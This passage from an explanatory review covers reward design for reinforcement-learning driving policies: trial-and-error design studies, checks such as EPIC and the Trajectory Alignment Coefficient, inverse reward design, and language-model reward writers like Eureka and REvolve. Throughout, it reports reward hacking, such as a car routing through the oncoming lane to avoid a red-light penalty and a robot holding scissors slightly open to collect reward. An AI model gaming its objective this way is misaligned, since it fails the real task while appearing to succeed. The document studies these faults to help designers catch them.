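No feature is necessary in every case. The first three systems worked in narrow worlds with an objective close to the metric, while Gigaflow and Rowe and colleagues relied more on varied training and a later choice of weights. The last row suggests that those two features alone are not enough. The network in that row that did better on collisions scored 29 on the CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

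Part of the gap comes from a loophole in the reward. The policy lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers watched, the car went round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, although its reward was very similar as far as the researchers know. Its network was about ten times as large and trained on 9,500 years of driving instead of 57. It also trained on different maps, so the comparison does not show whether more training stops a policy from exploiting the loophole.

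Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car with training a policy that also controlled up to ten others. Average performance was similar, although the self-play version received twice as many updates. Rowe and colleagues did find a benefit. Their simpler student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM when trained by self-play and 30.1 when it controlled only one car.

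All the self-play rewards in the table have small guidance terms. Under Rowe and colleagues' careful setting, a car that drives along its lane for a whole 20-second episode collects at most 0.05 for moving, compared with 1 for reaching its goal. It therefore gains little by driving around the block, which was the problem with a plain speed reward. CaRL's reward has a similar effect because it rewards only route completion.

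Gigaflow's designers did more than write a good reward formula. They repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of collisions and fixed errors in the simulator. They also used an automatic search to adjust the settings of PPO and the simulator, so their results do not show that the same reward would work with another algorithm.

### Could the tests have revealed a fault?

A benchmark can reveal a fault in the reward if it measures something the reward leaves out. CARLA exposed the loophole at traffic lights because it applies its own definition of running a red light. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations, so at most it would have penalised the car for using the oncoming lane.

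Collision rates don't measure other faults. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* includes 63 test scenes in which a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road approach the same junction or roundabout. The vehicle on the side road has to give way. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. The policy had apparently learned to avoid the other vehicle without learning which one has priority.

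Adding a reward term for yielding is not straightforward. The researchers say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle has yielded at a stop line.

Copies of one policy can avoid collisions through habits that human drivers do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Gigaflow's 3-million-km test could not detect this problem, because every driver was a copy of the same policy. Its results on the nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks are better evidence, but they do not show how it drives among people, because the scenes come from real traffic but a simple driver model controls the other cars.

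Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also compared their policy directly with human driving, using a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic simulation. The policy scored 0.62 for realism, higher than several methods trained on human data. Such a comparison can detect differences that nobody thought to penalise, but only in the aspects of motion it measures, and a single score does not show what those differences are.

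In NAVSIM's recorded scenes, Rowe and colleagues' student scored only 49.8 on extended comfort, which measures changes of plan, while the human-trained network scored 73.3. The teacher's reward penalised harsh acceleration but not changes of plan. That may not be the only cause, since the student also chooses its path by predicted PDM Score, which does not measure changes of plan either.

The safety driver in *Learning to Drive in a Day* could end an episode for a reason nobody had written down. A fault missing from the reward function could therefore still lower the car's return if it worried the driver enough to take over. The driver probably would not take over just because the ride was uncomfortable.

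## Why do designers miss the faults?

A few lines of arithmetic can reveal many of the faults described so far, such as a reward that gives a crash a higher score than staying parked. Yet experienced researchers used and published these rewards. One reason is that designers seldom calculate which behaviour a formula favours. They usually train a car with it, watch the car drive and adjust the formula until the driving looks right.

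### Trial and error

On the 200 m road, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The designer writes the reward as a sum of terms and guesses the weights.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward.
3. The designer watches the trained car and checks a performance metric, such as the share of trips it completes.
4. If the car weaves, the designer raises the lane weight w. If it will not move, the designer lowers a penalty or adds a reward for speed.
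5. The designer repeats steps 2 to 4 until the driving is satisfactory.

Designers who watch test drives will notice and remove a spectacular fault, such as a car driving in circles, but they are much more likely to miss a rare one. A car that crashes on one trip in 100 has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 test drives without a crash.

A fault can also go unnoticed because the car drives fairly well. Knox and colleagues warn that a shaping reward can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the car can reach. The designer sees the car learn faster, but not how much better it could have driven without that reward.

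Some faults do not show up on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that automate this kind of trial and error. Two of the researchers watched clips of simulated robots and judged whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were not always wrong when they disagreed with the scores, because some of the scores were easy to exploit. But a designer watching a car can similarly miss harsh braking, because it is easier to feel as a passenger than to see.

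### Fitting the reward to one set-up

Tuning a reward by trial and error can overfit it to the learning algorithm and its settings, as well as to the test roads. In the CARLA experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, the Roach reward produced better driving than CaRL's reward at a batch size of 256 but far worse driving at 1,024. A designer who compared the two only at the smaller size would have chosen Roach's.

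Designers may also miss faults because their early training runs are too short. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the car for longer once they have settled on a reward. The car may then learn high-scoring behaviour that it never reached in the short runs. On the 200 m road, for example, a car that has only learned to drive to the goal might, with more training, learn to circle for 100 seconds first.

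Adding the hardest-looking roads to the test set is not enough to keep a reward from overfitting to particular roads. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for choosing the test environments that most help a designer correct a reward. In tests with a simulated designer, it worked better than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including a road with only two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

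Overfitting can also mislead researchers who compare algorithms. If they tune the reward with one algorithm and then test a second on the same reward, the first has an unfair advantage.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may use it to tune a shaping reward, provided they keep that reward separate from the true one. They may also change the true reward after learning something new about what people want. For instance, a designer who watches a car squeeze past a cyclist may realise that the reward needs a term for clearance.

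### How common is it?

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020 at leading robotics and machine-learning venues or respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Eight of the ten teams described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error, starting from a weighted sum and adjusting its weights or terms.

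Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly include shaping rewards, and another two arguably do. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight of the papers with shaping. None of the eight separates the shaping rewards from the true reward, only two acknowledge using shaping, and only one discusses the harm it did.

That sample is small, but a later survey found a similar result. Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 reinforcement learning experts about their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said they had designed it by trial and error (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023).

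Two reviews of driving research suggest that practice has changed little since. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, from 2024, lists 13 papers that simply add their reward terms and nine that weight them by hand. It found no paper that adapts the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The only method it found for validating a driving reward was the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed. However, at least seven of the papers it covers were already among the 19 that Knox and colleagues reviewed, so it is weaker evidence about recent work than its date suggests.

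The same kinds of terms were still common in the 2025 review by Delavari and colleagues. However, a list of terms does not show how designers chose the weights, so this is only indirect evidence of trial and error.

CaRL and Gigaflow depend less on guessing weights before training, although Gigaflow's designers still used a good deal of trial and error.

### An experiment with 30 designers

Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of trial-and-error reward design when they did their survey. Booth and colleagues then studied these consequences in a simple artificial task, in which an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The performance metric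 is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The designer chooses the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

The thirty participants came from four US research universities. Most were graduate students, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or taken a course that covered it in depth. They had one hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward that had to work wherever the food and water were.

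Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each final reward and checked whether it achieved the best possible score on the metric. Sixteen of the 30 rewards failed in at least one layout. Twenty-five passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. A designer who happened to test an easy layout could therefore have missed the fault.

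One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks reasonable. The agent receives 0.3 on most of the steps it spends at the water. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 at every step until it drinks again.

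Most participants (83 per cent) designed their reward by judging how good each condition is on its own. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. Someone designing a reward for driving can easily make the same mistake, for instance by rewarding a car at every step for being near the goal.

Almost all the participants (97 per cent) also added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the performance metric alone.

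To study overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 combinations of the four numbers and ranked the combinations by the performance metric. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank before the change barely predicted its rank after it. For 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

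Each ranking was based on only ten runs per reward, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. But the largest differences appeared again in 1,000 further runs. With one reward, the agent was not hungry for about 13,000 of its 400,000 training steps when γ was 0.99, and for about 94,000 when γ was 0.8.

Participants' final choices were often overfitted too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. For 15 of them (68 per cent), another reward they had tried did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test makes overfitting easy to find. Participants tried about four rewards each, so the final one was compared with about three others under three algorithms, and a difference of 2 per cent of the maximum score was enough to count. Participants had also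 been asked only to make the reward work with their own algorithm.

### From a grid to a car

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task. It was small enough for them to calculate the best policy exactly, which let them count the faulty rewards. Designers usually cannot calculate the best policy exactly for a car with continuous speed and steering, so a similar fault would be harder to find.

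The most common mistake, judging each situation on its own, is not specific to grid worlds. It may be more likely in driving, where rewards have more terms and designers naturally think in terms of good positions and speeds. The overfitting result also has a parallel in continuous control, where changing the batch size reversed the ranking of the Roach and CaRL rewards.

The exact percentages are less likely to apply to a team designing a reward for driving. The participants had only an hour, seven of them were undergraduates, and a reward counted as a failure if it was wrong in even one layout. A driving team has more time and would probably notice a car that never set off. The team also has no exact metric to compare its reward with, because people disagree about what good driving is.

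### Reporting two numbers

The simplest check is to report the designed return beside the performance metric. Under the progress reward that ignores lost distance, a car that circles and one that stops after 10 m both complete no trips. The circling car earns a return of 382 and the stopped car earns 10, compared with 200 for a clean drive. The reward is therefore at fault only for the circling car, which earns more than a clean drive would.

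Knox and colleagues also recommend reporting the return with and without the shaping reward. If only the return with shaping rises during training, the car is getting better at collecting the shaping reward but not at the task.

Designers cannot detect a fault from the reward or the evaluation metric if neither measures it. For example, if the reward measures only progress and the metric counts only arrivals, neither will show that the ride is uncomfortable. The metric is also a weak check on the reward when researchers use the same formula for both, as when they train a planner on the PDM Score and then report that score.

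### Ranking pairs of drives

Designers can compare the returns of two drives without training an agent, as Knox and colleagues did with crashing and staying parked. A single pair ranked in the wrong order proves that the reward has a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the drive with the lower return.

A reward function that ranks pairs of behaviours correctly may still have faults, because the test covers only the pairs that somebody thought of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes searching by hand for every behaviour that a driving reward might wrongly encourage as impractical. It suggests starting from software that generates dangerous traffic scenarios automatically. That would help with collisions, but it could miss faults on roads that look easy, like the nearly empty one in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*.

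### Measuring the distance between rewards

Another approach is to calculate how far a reward is from a correct one. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance in 2021, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes from each reward any part that has the form of a potential-based bonus, then calculates the correlation ρ between the remaining rewards over a large sample of single steps. The distance is

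√((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 when the remaining rewards rise and fall in exact proportion and 1 when they are exact opposites.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* points out the main obstacle to using EPIC, which is that the designer needs a correct reward to compare against. EPIC can still help when the correct reward is known but too sparse to learn from. It can also measure how much a revision has changed a reward.

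The distance between two reward functions depends on the sample of steps used to compute it. If the sample contains no collisions, two functions that differ only in their collision penalty are at distance 0, even if one penalty is 50 and the other is 2 million.

Removing potential-based bonuses can also hide important differences. Without discounting, the progress term on the 200 m road is potential-based, so EPIC removes it. If we leave out collisions, only the lane penalty remains. The penalties for w = 0.5 and w = 1 are perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0. But when a car is parked at the 150 m mark, the best policy is to pass it when w = 0.5 and to stop behind it when w = 1.

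### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score that needs no correct reward, only a person's preferences. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the returns agree with that person's choices between pairs of drives:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the ranking by returns, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

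The person ranks four drives on the 200 m road from 1 (best) to 4. The reward function uses w = 1 and a collision penalty of 50.

| Drive | Person's rank | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole road on the centre line | 1 | 200 | 87 |
| Whole road half a metre off centre | 2 | 100 | 43 |
| Stays parked | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 4 | 50 | 45 |

Four drives make six pairs. Without discounting, the returns put one pair in the wrong order, because the crash has a higher return than staying parked. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With γ = 0.99, the crash also has a higher return than the complete drive half a metre off centre, so two pairs are in the wrong order and the coefficient falls to (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The coefficient therefore depends on both the reward and the discount factor.

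If the designer raises the collision penalty to 100, crashing and parking have the same undiscounted return, and the coefficient is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. With a penalty of 200, the coefficient is 1 in both columns.

A reward function can have a coefficient of 1 and still be unsafe. With a crash penalty of 200 and no discounting, a car that crashes on two trips out of three gets as much reward on average as one that stays parked. The designer can't see this from the four drives because the outcome of each is certain. The original version of the coefficient also covers preferences between distributions of drives, so the designer could ask whether people would rather have a parked car or one that crashes on one trip in ten. Most would choose the parked car, and the coefficient would drop below 1.

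### Does the score help designers?

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a user study in which 11 practitioners tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task where a spacecraft must land between two flags using continuous controls. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted.

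All the participants saw the returns of both landings in each pair, updated whenever they changed a weight. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Nobody trained an agent during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
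| Average success rate | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in success was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), though a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less workload. Those without it could have worked out the same agreement from the returns, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve.

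The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants. The figures for the group without the coefficient are what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. The results still suggest that tuning weights is hard in continuous control too, since the task's default reward gives a success rate of 1.00.

The study assumed that the eight terms were enough to describe the task, so it did not test whether the coefficient helps designers notice a missing term. A low coefficient might make a designer suspect that a term is missing, but only if some pairs contain drives that differ in what that term would measure.

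The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. If there are 148 pairs and no ties, one wrong pair lowers the score from 1 to 0.986, whether it involves a fatal crash or a slightly uneven landing. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that the score may mislead designers if the stated preferences it relies on do not reflect what the person believes.

### Behaviour that nobody has seen yet

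A reward can pass every comparison on a set of recorded drives and still fail once training begins. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward learned from data can be accurate on that data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because training changes the agent's behaviour, which takes it into situations that were rare or absent in the data.

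Hand-written rewards carry the same risk. The four drives in the earlier table are all on an empty road, and with w = 1 and a collision penalty of 200, the coefficient for them is 1. But if a car is parked at the 150 m mark, stopping behind it returns 150 and passing it returns 140. If the designer had included that pair, they would have seen the fault in the coefficient before training. Otherwise, the designer can add the trained car's drives to the set and repeat the comparison, which will show the fault only if the test roads include a parked car.

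## Can the reward be learned or written by a language model instead?

Checking a reward before training reveals only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to depend less on the exact formula a designer writes. A robot can treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants. It can also learn a reward from people's driving or from their judgements of driving. Alternatively, a language model can write the formula and revise it after each round of training.

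### The written reward as evidence

Suppose a designer tests the reward for the 200 m road only when it is empty, and settles on w = 1. Any positive w would have produced the same driving, so we can infer little from the choice of 1 about what the car should do behind a parked vehicle.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a method that takes this into account. The robot does not maximise the written reward. It infers which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write this one for the environments the designer had in mind. The method assumes that

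P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour that is good under the true reward in the training environment. The number β represents the designer's assumed competence. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. On the empty road, weights of 0.1, 1 and 2 all make driving on the centre line the best policy, so they remain equally plausible if they were equally plausible beforehand.

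In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through it. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free training environment, so the robot should consider that reward just as likely to be what she meant.

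Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grids. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. A robot that used the inference crossed lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched on all the training terrain, but one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the one that used the inference went to a target that both sensors classified as a target.

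The method also helped when the robot had no lava sensor and only 50 noisy measurements of each square. All the robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

### Planning for the worst case

The inference leaves the robot with a range of possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward over this range. Maximising the average reward would have ignored the uncertainty, because it is the same as using a single reward with average weights.

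The robot's choice can depend on its reference point, the behaviour it compares each path with. Suppose a car is parked at the 150 m mark, and the true w could be anything from 0.1 to 2. Passing the car earns 50 − 60w more than stopping, which is between +44 and −70. If stopping counts as zero, the worst case for passing is −70, so the robot stops. If passing counts as zero, the worst case for stopping is −44, so the robot passes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this problem and tried several reference points. The average behaviour in training worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

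Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. For the car on the 200 m road, asking the designer one question about parked vehicles would help more than planning cautiously.

In the experiments, the researchers drew the written reward at random or chose it themselves, rather than getting it from real designers. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, whereas most of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake of judging each state on its own. The method assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in training, so it would not have fixed the first reward for Fernandes and colleagues' model car, which led the car to crash on its own test track.

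### One environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same inference to make rewards easier to write. Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, and a change that improves behaviour in one environment often makes it worse in another. Here, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm looks for true rewards that would explain all of them.

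Here is how it could work on the 200 m road. Passing either obstacle means driving 2 m off centre for 30 steps.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Weights that produce it | Weight the designer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Drive on the centre line | Above 0 | 1 |
| Parked car at 150 m | Pass it | Below 0.83 | 0.3 |
| Road works at 170 m | Stop behind them | Above 0.5 | 2 |

None of the three written weights works in every environment, and neither does their average of 1.1. But the behaviour they produce is consistent with any true weight between 0.5 and 0.83, and the algorithm can find this range without the designer searching for it.

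The method cannot add a term that the formula lacks. If the road works were at 150 m and the parked car at 170 m, w would have to be above 0.83 for the first and below 0.5 for the second. No weight would satisfy both conditions, because the formula does not distinguish road works from a parked car. A designer could notice the problem from this conflict, but the algorithm alone would only find a compromise.

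Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid navigation task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4 per cent less time on average. It also reduced regret, the shortfall in true reward in new environments, by 69.8 per cent.

In follow-up studies on grids, the method saved less on average, cutting time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent. It helped most when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. With five environments it saved time, but with three, seven or nine the difference in time was not significant.

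Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they were supposed to produce, to keep them from interpreting the task differently. Participants therefore did not have to decide what good behaviour looked like. A designer of a driving reward has to make that decision, and may not know how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward weights from demonstrations instead of using a written reward. One common version assumes that people choose a drive with probability proportional to exp(return), so better drives are more likely but mistakes are possible. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the demonstrated drives most likely. Inverse reward design is closely related, and one approximation of it computes the robot's behaviour under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations.

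Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. If people only demonstrate driving along the centre of an empty road, any positive lane weight fits their driving. If they never crash, a collision penalty of 50 and one of 2 million both make their drives the best available. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds the same amount to every drive between the same two points, so comparing those drives can't show whether the reward includes the bonus.

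Ratner and colleagues measured this ambiguity by counting how many weight settings produced exactly the desired path. When many settings did, participants found one quickly, but those rewards tended to work worse in new environments. Participants took longer in harder environments, but their choices there gave more information about the true reward. Similarly, a driving demonstration on an empty road is easy for a reward to match but gives little information about the true reward.

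More demonstrations reduce the ambiguity only if the reward can express what the people care about. Suppose a driver always passes a cyclist with an offset of 2.5 m, although 2 m would avoid a collision. The only adjustable term is the lane penalty. Over 30 steps, the wider pass loses 75w and the narrower one 60w, so the model's probability that the driver chooses the wider one is

1 / (1 + e^(15w))

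At w = 0.1 this is 18 per cent, and at w = 0.5 it is less than 0.1 per cent. If w cannot be negative, the best fit to these passes is w = 0, so the learned reward gives the car no reason to stay in its lane on an empty road. If w can be negative, the best fit rewards the car for leaving the lane centre. Adding demonstrations on an empty road would raise w, but the compromise would fit neither kind of driving well.

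A term for the distance to the cyclist would solve the problem, but the designer has to think of it, just as they would when writing a reward by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. If their robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward.

A neural network can learn its own features, but it can fit the same demonstrations in many more ways. It is also harder to check, because it has no short formula and so a designer can't repeat the arithmetic used on the 200 m road.

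Some recent driving planners use demonstrations without inferring why people drove as they did. Luo and colleagues' 2025 planner, for example, earns extra reward for ending near the point a human driver reached. This discourages strange driving but also penalises a car for stopping early behind a pedestrian who was not there when the human drove past. A similar term in Qwen-Drive's reward did not keep the planner on the road in Zhu and colleagues' playback tests.

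### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often tell which of two drives is better even when they could not demonstrate the better one. In a common model, the probability that someone prefers drive A to drive B is

1 / (1 + e^(return of B − return of A))

The algorithm adjusts the reward until these probabilities match people's choices. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses similar comparisons to check a reward a designer has written, whereas this method uses them to produce one.

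Comparisons can include crashes, which careful demonstrations leave out. But as with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, people have to judge risks as well as guaranteed outcomes. Otherwise, the learned collision penalty may be far too small.

Rewards learned from comparisons also have the problem that Fluri and colleagues describe, because training leads the car into situations the comparisons did not cover. Collecting new comparisons after each round of training reduces it, since people then judge what the car has learned to do.

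Software can also make the comparisons. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a 2025 method for the racing game Gran Turismo in which one model describes pairs of video clips and a language model picks the better driver. A person comments only on the winner of each round. This takes much less human effort than asking people about every pair, but the reward depends on what the models detect in the clips.

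### Eureka

In the Gran Turismo method, a language model also writes the reward as computer code. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on GPT-4. It automates the trial and error that human designers go through:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
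2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A separate task score, which people have written in advance, measures how well each policy does.
4. The system keeps the best candidate and summarises how its reward terms and the task score changed during training.
5. The language model reads this summary and writes 16 revised versions.

Eureka runs five rounds per search and repeats the search five times, so it can generate up to 400 reward functions per task. The summary in step 4 helps the model find which term is causing trouble. For example, a term that stays constant throughout training gives the policy nothing to improve. On nine of the tasks, leaving the term-by-term values out of the summary lowered the average score by 28.6 per cent.

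Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, including walking, flying a quadcopter and handling objects. They report that its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent seems to include ties, because they report elsewhere that Eureka did at least as well as the experts on 24 tasks, which is 83 per cent of 29.

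On the tasks Ma and colleagues tested, starting Eureka's search from a human-written reward worked better than using either one alone. They suggest that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

Eureka's weak point is the task score. If the score for the 200 m road were the number of metres driven in 120 seconds, the search would favour a reward that made the car circle, however well the language model understood the task. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not match what people want. They also replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait, although it was slightly slower.

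### REvolve and human preferences

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) point out in *REvolve* that designers who could write a good task score for driving could probably write a good reward too. Their system therefore uses human preferences as the score. In each round, ten people each compare 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second driving clips. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns their choices into a score for each policy. People also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 uses this feedback to revise the reward code.

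REvolve also keeps several groups of reward functions instead of only the best function. GPT-4 creates each new reward by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two. A new reward joins a group if its score is at least the group's average.

Hazra and colleagues tested the system in the AirSim driving simulator, where the car chose from 66 fixed actions. Training took seven rounds of about 50 hours each on 16 graphics processors. A new group of people then compared the best policies with each other and with a human driver. The researchers also used the best reward functions to train new policies from scratch in two unfamiliar settings, one with marked lanes and new scenery and one with heavier traffic.

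| Driver | Elo rating | Steps completed, new scenery (of 1,500) | Steps completed, heavier traffic (of 1,000) | Hand-written score, heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1,146 | 135 | 0.68 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 759 | 99 | 0.57 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 710 | 71 | 0.48 |

On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's rating means that people would prefer its driving to the expert-designed reward's about 74 per cent of the time, and to human driving about 48 per cent of the time. Hazra and colleagues had carefully tuned the expert reward's weights by exhaustive search, but they report results from only two random seeds.

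The near-tie with the human driver applies to short clips from the original setting. In heavier traffic, the REvolve car completed only 135 of 1,000 steps on average. Hazra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that its vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the reward was only partly at fault, and the vision failures would also explain why all three learned drivers did badly.

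The hand-written score in the last column barely reflects the failure. REvolve scores 0.68 after completing 13.5 per cent of the steps, while the human scores 0.75 after completing all of them. A system that used this score to improve its rewards would gain little by making the car complete more steps.

### Walking without walking

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, presents BIRD, a benchmark for systems that design rewards by repeated training and revision. It implements 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them, along with two new ones, on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5, a much newer language model than GPT-4, wrote the rewards.

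Two of the tasks are for a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk or crawl forward at 1 m/s. The benchmark's own hand-written reward multiplies terms for posture, forward speed and low effort. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75 per cent on this reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, rating them 2 or less on a five-point scale, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

The only two raters both co-wrote the paper. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings were at least consistent, with 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid being the lowest possible. They also gave the humanoid clips low marks for completing the task, so they objected to more than the style of the movement.

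The researchers also wrote two simple movement scripts by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Nobody would call either behaviour walking, but both scored about as well on the benchmark's reward as the nine learned policies. The scripts involved no training, so their high scores must come from the reward itself rather than from an accident of reinforcement learning.

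Most methods in the comparison used this reward to rank their candidates on the humanoid tasks. A language model that writes better code for such a ranking will find more ways to score highly, including bad ones. Two methods never used the benchmark's reward and relied instead on a model that judged video frames, but they did not produce consistently natural movement either.

For poor policies, the video judge's ratings matched the benchmark scores about as well as human ratings did. For the best policies, the judge's average error almost doubled, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. The benchmark score is imperfect, as the humanoid shows, so the judge's rating may be the more accurate one in some of these disagreements. But if the judge cannot distinguish a good policy from a very good one, it cannot guide the search once only subtle faults remain.

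Repeated revision improved the trained policies, as measured by the benchmark's reward, but did not bring the generated rewards closer to that reward. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance between the generated and benchmark rewards rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods tested. This is not a fault in itself, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, but it means that a high score is no evidence that the generated reward captures what the designer values.

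### How often do generated rewards fail?

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated how often generated rewards lead to reward hacking in 20 tasks where simulated robot hands handle objects. The rewards came from Eureka and from URDP (Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process), in which a language model chooses the reward terms and a statistical search tunes them.

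| Result of training on the reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| High reward but failed task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Almost no reward and no success | 21.2% | 12.6% |

In one case, a robot had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model's reward function included a reward for the scissors being open. The robot held them slightly open and collected the reward without finishing the task. A car exploits the same kind of fault when it stops just short of its goal to collect a reward for being nearby.

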